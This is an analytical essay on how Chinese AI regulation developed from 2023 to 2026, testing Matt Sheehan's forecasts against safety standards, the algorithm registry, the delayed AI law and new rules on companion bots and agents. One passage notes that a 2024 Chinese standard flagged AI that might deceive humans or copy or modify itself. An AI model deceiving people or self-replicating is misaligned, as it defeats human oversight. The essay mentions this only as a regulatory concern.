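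The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filings, so a company that wants clearance has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models rapidly.

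The tests mostly cover content. In 2024, TC260 also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no numerical test for any of these. The 2025 standard leaves that passage out. Passing the tests shows that a model usually avoids the listed kinds of harmful content, but it provides little evidence about whether the model is dangerous in other ways.

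The standards also bear on two of Sheehan's structural claims. His point about algorithms fits the first two rules better than what came later. The numerical tests cover training data and answers, so a company could pass them with almost any algorithm. Sheehan allowed for this in 2023, when he noted that the rules already dealt with data and outcomes too.

The claim about iteration holds up well, though the changes may have caused less confusion than one would expect from the number of documents. A chatbot developer had to follow the deep synthesis rules, two versions of the generative AI measures and several versions of the tests within three years. But the main thresholds stayed the same from October 2023, so a company that had prepared for the first draft would not have had to start again.

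Some of the people who wanted softer rules also helped write the tests. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who had written an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", is listed as a main drafter of both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. Baidu is listed as a drafting organisation for both, and DeepSeek joined for the second. These lists are better evidence of outside influence than a resemblance between a proposal and a rule, although they do not show who wrote what.

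### What the registry shows

Regulators accepted filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It sees the increase as a sign that China is more confident of controlling its models' output. The algorithm registry is far larger, with 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues. Generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of those algorithms, or about 3,900, and technical support for generative AI made up another 20 percent.

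These figures almost certainly come from different filing tracks. The smaller ones seem to count large-model filings, which require substantive review, while the larger ones count algorithm filings, which do not. It would be a mistake to read the 5,822 entries as a count of models that had passed the government's safety tests.

Seventy-six percent of the organisations had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had only two, the first of them published in June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. The registry can therefore give outsiders an early look at companies they have not heard of, even though each entry contains very little information. Outsiders have to compile the entries themselves, because the CAC publishes them in batches of Word documents that cannot be searched together.

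Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers companies up to RMB 1 million (roughly US$140,000) for each registered algorithm, citing a notice from the industry bureau of Nanshan, one of the city's districts. Such payments encourage companies to comply, but they also make the number of entries a less reliable measure of the industry's growth, since a company may register an algorithm partly for the money.

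The CAC now has separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm. The one for recommendation algorithms covers content diversity, for example, and those for generative AI cover data and model security. The templates suggest that CAC officials or their advisers have learned a good deal since the meeting with ByteDance. They don't guarantee that reviews are done well, however, and Pi and colleagues studied how the registers are designed, not how well they work.

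The comparison with New York and Britain also shows a limit Sheehan sees in the Chinese rules, which is that they protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. New York's directory and Britain's register cover algorithms that public bodies use. Nobody checks the entries in Britain's register, and in 2025 one for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse still lacked its promised impact assessment. But people can still learn something from the register about how their government uses algorithms. China's registry covers companies, and the government gets much more information about them from it than the public does.

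## How Sheehan's forecasts and model have fared, 2023 to 2026

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan expected China to keep issuing targeted rules and eventually pass a national AI law that built on them. He also thought the CAC might struggle to keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, and that the science ministry, MOST, might regain influence.

### A national AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start drafting an AI law that year to submit to the legislature. Chinese scholars expected a broad, horizontal law on top of the existing narrow rules. Sheehan called the law a "capstone" and thought it could matter as much for global AI governance as the EU's AI Act.

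China still had no such law in November 2026. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Scott Singer wrote that the government had delayed the law and adjusted existing rules instead while it tried to help Chinese companies catch up after ChatGPT.

Officials spoke about the law in firmer terms as 2026 went on. CGTN (2026) reported that in March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that by November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was promising to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

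The formal plans make AI legislation look less likely than the speeches do. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the cabinet's list of 14 bills to send to the legislature that year and 28 more to prepare, but AI legislation appears only in the preface. The legislature's own plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), asks the relevant bodies to research and draft AI bills, with deliberation if circumstances allow. At a Standing Committee session that closed on 6 November, lawmakers adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They also ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

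Some Chinese scholars present the wait as deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China's path is to solve concrete problems field by field and write a unified law when conditions are right. Zhi argued that legislators first need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the current rules work, and that a comprehensive law written too early could end up as a list of vague principles. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but the State Council is unlikely to have announced a draft in 2023 if it had intended to wait this long, so the explanation is probably partly hindsight.

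Zhi does support Sheehan's view of what the law would contain. He wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessments from ministerial rules into higher-ranking law. Sheehan seems to have been right about the direction but too optimistic about how soon the government would act on its announcement.

Meanwhile, legislators have been adding AI provisions to other laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law has some, and Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions* (2026) reports that the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law reviewed by lawmakers in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. If this continues, China could write its narrow approach into statute without a capstone law.

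### Who leads now

The CAC still signs first on rules for AI services, but the NDRC now regularly signs second. It did so on the generative AI measures in July 2023, on rules for AI companions in April 2026 and on guidelines for AI agents the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials judge an agency's influence partly by signing order, and budgets and careers depend on that influence. The NDRC has also promoted reviews of new regulations' economic effects, particularly on business confidence.

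The CAC did come under pressure, but from economic planners rather than scientists. MOST signed neither the companion rules nor the agent guidelines. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan named MOST, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator as the main agencies after the CAC. His list left out the NDRC, but he published the paper a few days before the final generative AI measures came out with the NDRC's name on them.

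Sheehan also doubted, correctly, that the CAC could lead on subjects such as autonomous vehicles. The State Council's plan assigns drafting of the road traffic revision to the Ministry of Public Security. Most of the public promises about the national AI law have come from the NDRC and the Ministry of Justice. That does not show who is writing it, but if the NDRC has a large part, the law will probably be easier on industry than one the CAC wrote alone.

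### Targeted rules since 2025

Sheehan's forecast of more targeted rules has been his most accurate. The table below relies on the Carnegie Endowment for the labelling measures, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) for the next two rows, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) for the last row.

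| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | Adopted March 2025, in force from September 2025 | Visible labels on AI-generated content, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| Ethics review measures | Issued 20 March 2026 | Ethics committees and reviews for AI work that poses ethical risks; outside experts for some high-risk work |
| Companion measures | Issued 10 April 2026, in force from 15 July 2026 | Limits on AI that offers continuing emotional interaction |
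| Agent guidelines | Issued 8 May 2026 | General policy on AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user |

The measures on AI companions followed the pattern Sheehan describes quite closely. Chatbots that play friends or partners had become popular, and there were signs that children were growing dependent on them. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. The CAC released a draft for comment on 27 December 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), and issued the final text with four other agencies three and a half months later.

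Under the measures, companies cannot offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. They must not flatter users excessively or encourage emotional dependence. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Many of the requirements are familiar from earlier regulations. A company must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must send the report to the provincial CAC office, and app stores must check that it has done the assessment and sent the report. The existing duties on algorithm filing, labels and training data still apply. The ordinary fine, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, is the same as in the 2021 recommendation algorithm rules, although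 the maximum doubles when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

The drafters may also have narrowed the rules after consultation, as they did with generative AI. The final measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) had described the draft as part of an effort to govern a category that included personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. This only suggests that the rules were narrowed, because the law firm's description of the category may not match the draft's wording.

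By the time the rules took effect, several large platforms, including Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had announced they were suspending their AI agent features. The rules are a likely but unconfirmed cause, since Xinhua's article on them mentions the suspensions without giving the companies' reasons.

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the agent guidelines as high-level opinions that promote development and security together. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) calls them highly significant because they treat agents as a subject of governance, not just as another application of language models. If the earlier pattern holds, binding rules on agents will follow. Observers using Sheehan's method would look for early signs like these guidelines.

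The case of jobs is less clear. In June 2026 Sheehan listed AI-related job losses among the subjects that Chinese regulation had expanded to cover, but he named no particular rule. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, was still promising that summer to respond to AI's effects on employment and income distribution. The policy therefore seems to have been in preparation, with no rule yet in force.

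None of the rules in the table is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models either, though the subject has gained political attention. In July 2024 the party called for an AI safety supervision system, and Xi later warned a Politburo study session of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024. Regulators have not yet turned these voluntary commitments into legal requirements.

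### Four eras of control and growth

The funnel helps explain what goes into a rule, but it gives little idea of when China will be strict. Singer and Sheehan took up that question in their 2025 paper. They argue that leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically and economically strong, and loosen it when they feel weak. They divide the period since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
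|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, very little regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, and ahead in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | First two AI rules; investigations and fines for technology companies |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and worried about American chip controls | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; high youth unemployment | Softer generative AI measures; national law delayed |
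| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; venture investment in AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Labelling measures, but also a campaign to spread AI through the economy |

Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper describes 2025 as the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth have moved in opposite directions. Greater confidence gave leaders a reason to tighten control over AI, even though slower growth was a reason not to. Singer and Sheehan saw some early signs of tightening. Provincial officials were reportedly screening DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of its staff had reportedly handed in their passports. They did not predict whether confidence or the economy would have more influence on policy.

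Their own evidence suggests that 2025 was not entirely new, because the two factors had also pointed in different directions during the Go-Go Era. Growth was strong then, but leaders thought China was behind in AI, and China regulated lightly. If that era is a guide, confidence about technology matters more than growth, and China should have tightened considerably after DeepSeek's success. The record since then has been mixed. The companion measures are strict but cover a small part of the industry, and the agent guidelines promote the technology as much as they restrain it. The theory is hard to test with only four eras, one of them unfinished.

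The 2025 paper attributes the main changes in policy to the leadership's mood. This fits the funnel, whose first two layers cover economic conditions and the party's outlook. But it differs somewhat from Sheehan's 2023 paper on how much each layer matters, since the 2023 paper puts most of the activity in the other two layers.

The two accounts are compatible if leaders mostly decide how much regulation the country can bear, and experts and officials decide what it says. The histories of the first two rules support this division. The CAC commissioned work on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in early 2019, during the supposedly permissive Go-Go Era, and finished the rules during the crackdown. The strict draft on generative AI came out in April 2023, several months into the Catch-Up Era. Officials evidently start work on rules even in permissive eras, and do not immediately notice when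 an era has ended. The cycle explains the strictness of a finished rule better than its origin.

### Catching up under regulation

In his June 2026 reply to Trump, Sheehan also argued that the "small, fast, flexible" approach (*xiao, kuai, ling*) to rulemaking was one reason China could regulate heavily and still produce competitive AI companies. Regulators left many details to technical standards that companies and researchers helped to write. Years of meetings with companies also taught officials about the technology, which in Sheehan's view made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

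Zhi Zhenfeng also uses the phrase for the same approach in Legal Daily, so it is not only a label for foreign readers. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, describes there the reusable governance tools that China developed while regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. Dai's account and the older *beian* systems both suggest that the reuse began before the algorithm registry.

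Sheehan argues that what he calls fundamentals, namely capital, research talent and computing power, matter much more than policy. He does not credit regulation itself with closing the gap with America.

Of these, only talent can explain much of the catch-up. Sheehan writes that American companies have far more capital and computing power, and that these helped them regain some of their advantage over the past year. So China narrowed the gap despite being short of both. He also mentions the engineering resources of large companies such as Alibaba, which may explain the catch-up better than capital or chips do.

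China's experience refutes the strong claim that a country cannot both regulate AI and compete. It is much weaker evidence of how far regulation held Chinese companies back, because nobody knows how they would have done under lighter rules. Some companies gave up on generative AI for industrial applications because of the rules, but Sheehan does not say how many there were or how good their models might have been.

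In their 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that China relaxed its approach after ChatGPT because leaders wanted companies to catch up, which further complicates the American lesson. The exemption for models not offered to the public also let a company train and improve a model before facing the tests. An American opponent of regulation could fairly reply that China caught up after its officials had decided to regulate less than they had planned. Sheehan could correctly answer that the remaining rules were still far more demanding than the voluntary testing in Trump's order, and that may be enough for the argument he was making in June.

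### How heavy is the regulation?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes the same period rather differently. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Zhang describes "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology grow and steps in quickly once its problems become visible and politically important. Zhang argues that this tolerance was central to the early growth of China's internet companies and that regulators have taken a similar stance on generative AI. The drawback is that regulation swings sharply and scares investors, as the earlier crackdown on technology companies did.

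Sheehan considers China's AI regulations the most burdensome in the world, while Zhang considers the state permissive. They disagree partly about what to count. Sheehan emphasises what companies must do before they release a model, and some companies waited months, which is good evidence that the burden was real. Zhang's account fits the softened measures, the low fines and the long delay of the national law. A developer could find the system slow before release and fairly tolerant afterwards.

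Zhang's model fits some rules better than others. Toutiao had years to grow before the party objected, and companion apps were already widespread when the CAC proposed limits. Generative AI is a poor example of regulators waiting for problems before they act, because the CAC published its strict draft less than five months after ChatGPT appeared and showed tolerance only in the final version.

The accounts also differ on what regulation is for. Zhang calls law "critical infrastructure for innovation", and the best example is autonomous driving, because driverless cars cannot use public roads until the state changes the rules. Zhang argues that in such cases China's hierarchy lets it coordinate legislation, permits and local trials faster than a democracy can. As of March 2026, Zhang counts robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones. Sheehan's papers contain little about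 rules that make a technology possible, which mostly fall outside their scope.

Sheehan's account of rival ministries resembles what China scholars have long called "fragmented authoritarianism," a system in which agencies bargain over policy beneath a powerful leadership. The NDRC's rise fits that description well. It is harder to reconcile with Zhang's emphasis on a hierarchy that can align its parts, though Zhang limits the claim to sectors the leadership has decided are strategic. Leaders have called AI strategic since 2017, but in late 2026 their ministries were still promising to speed up the AI law.
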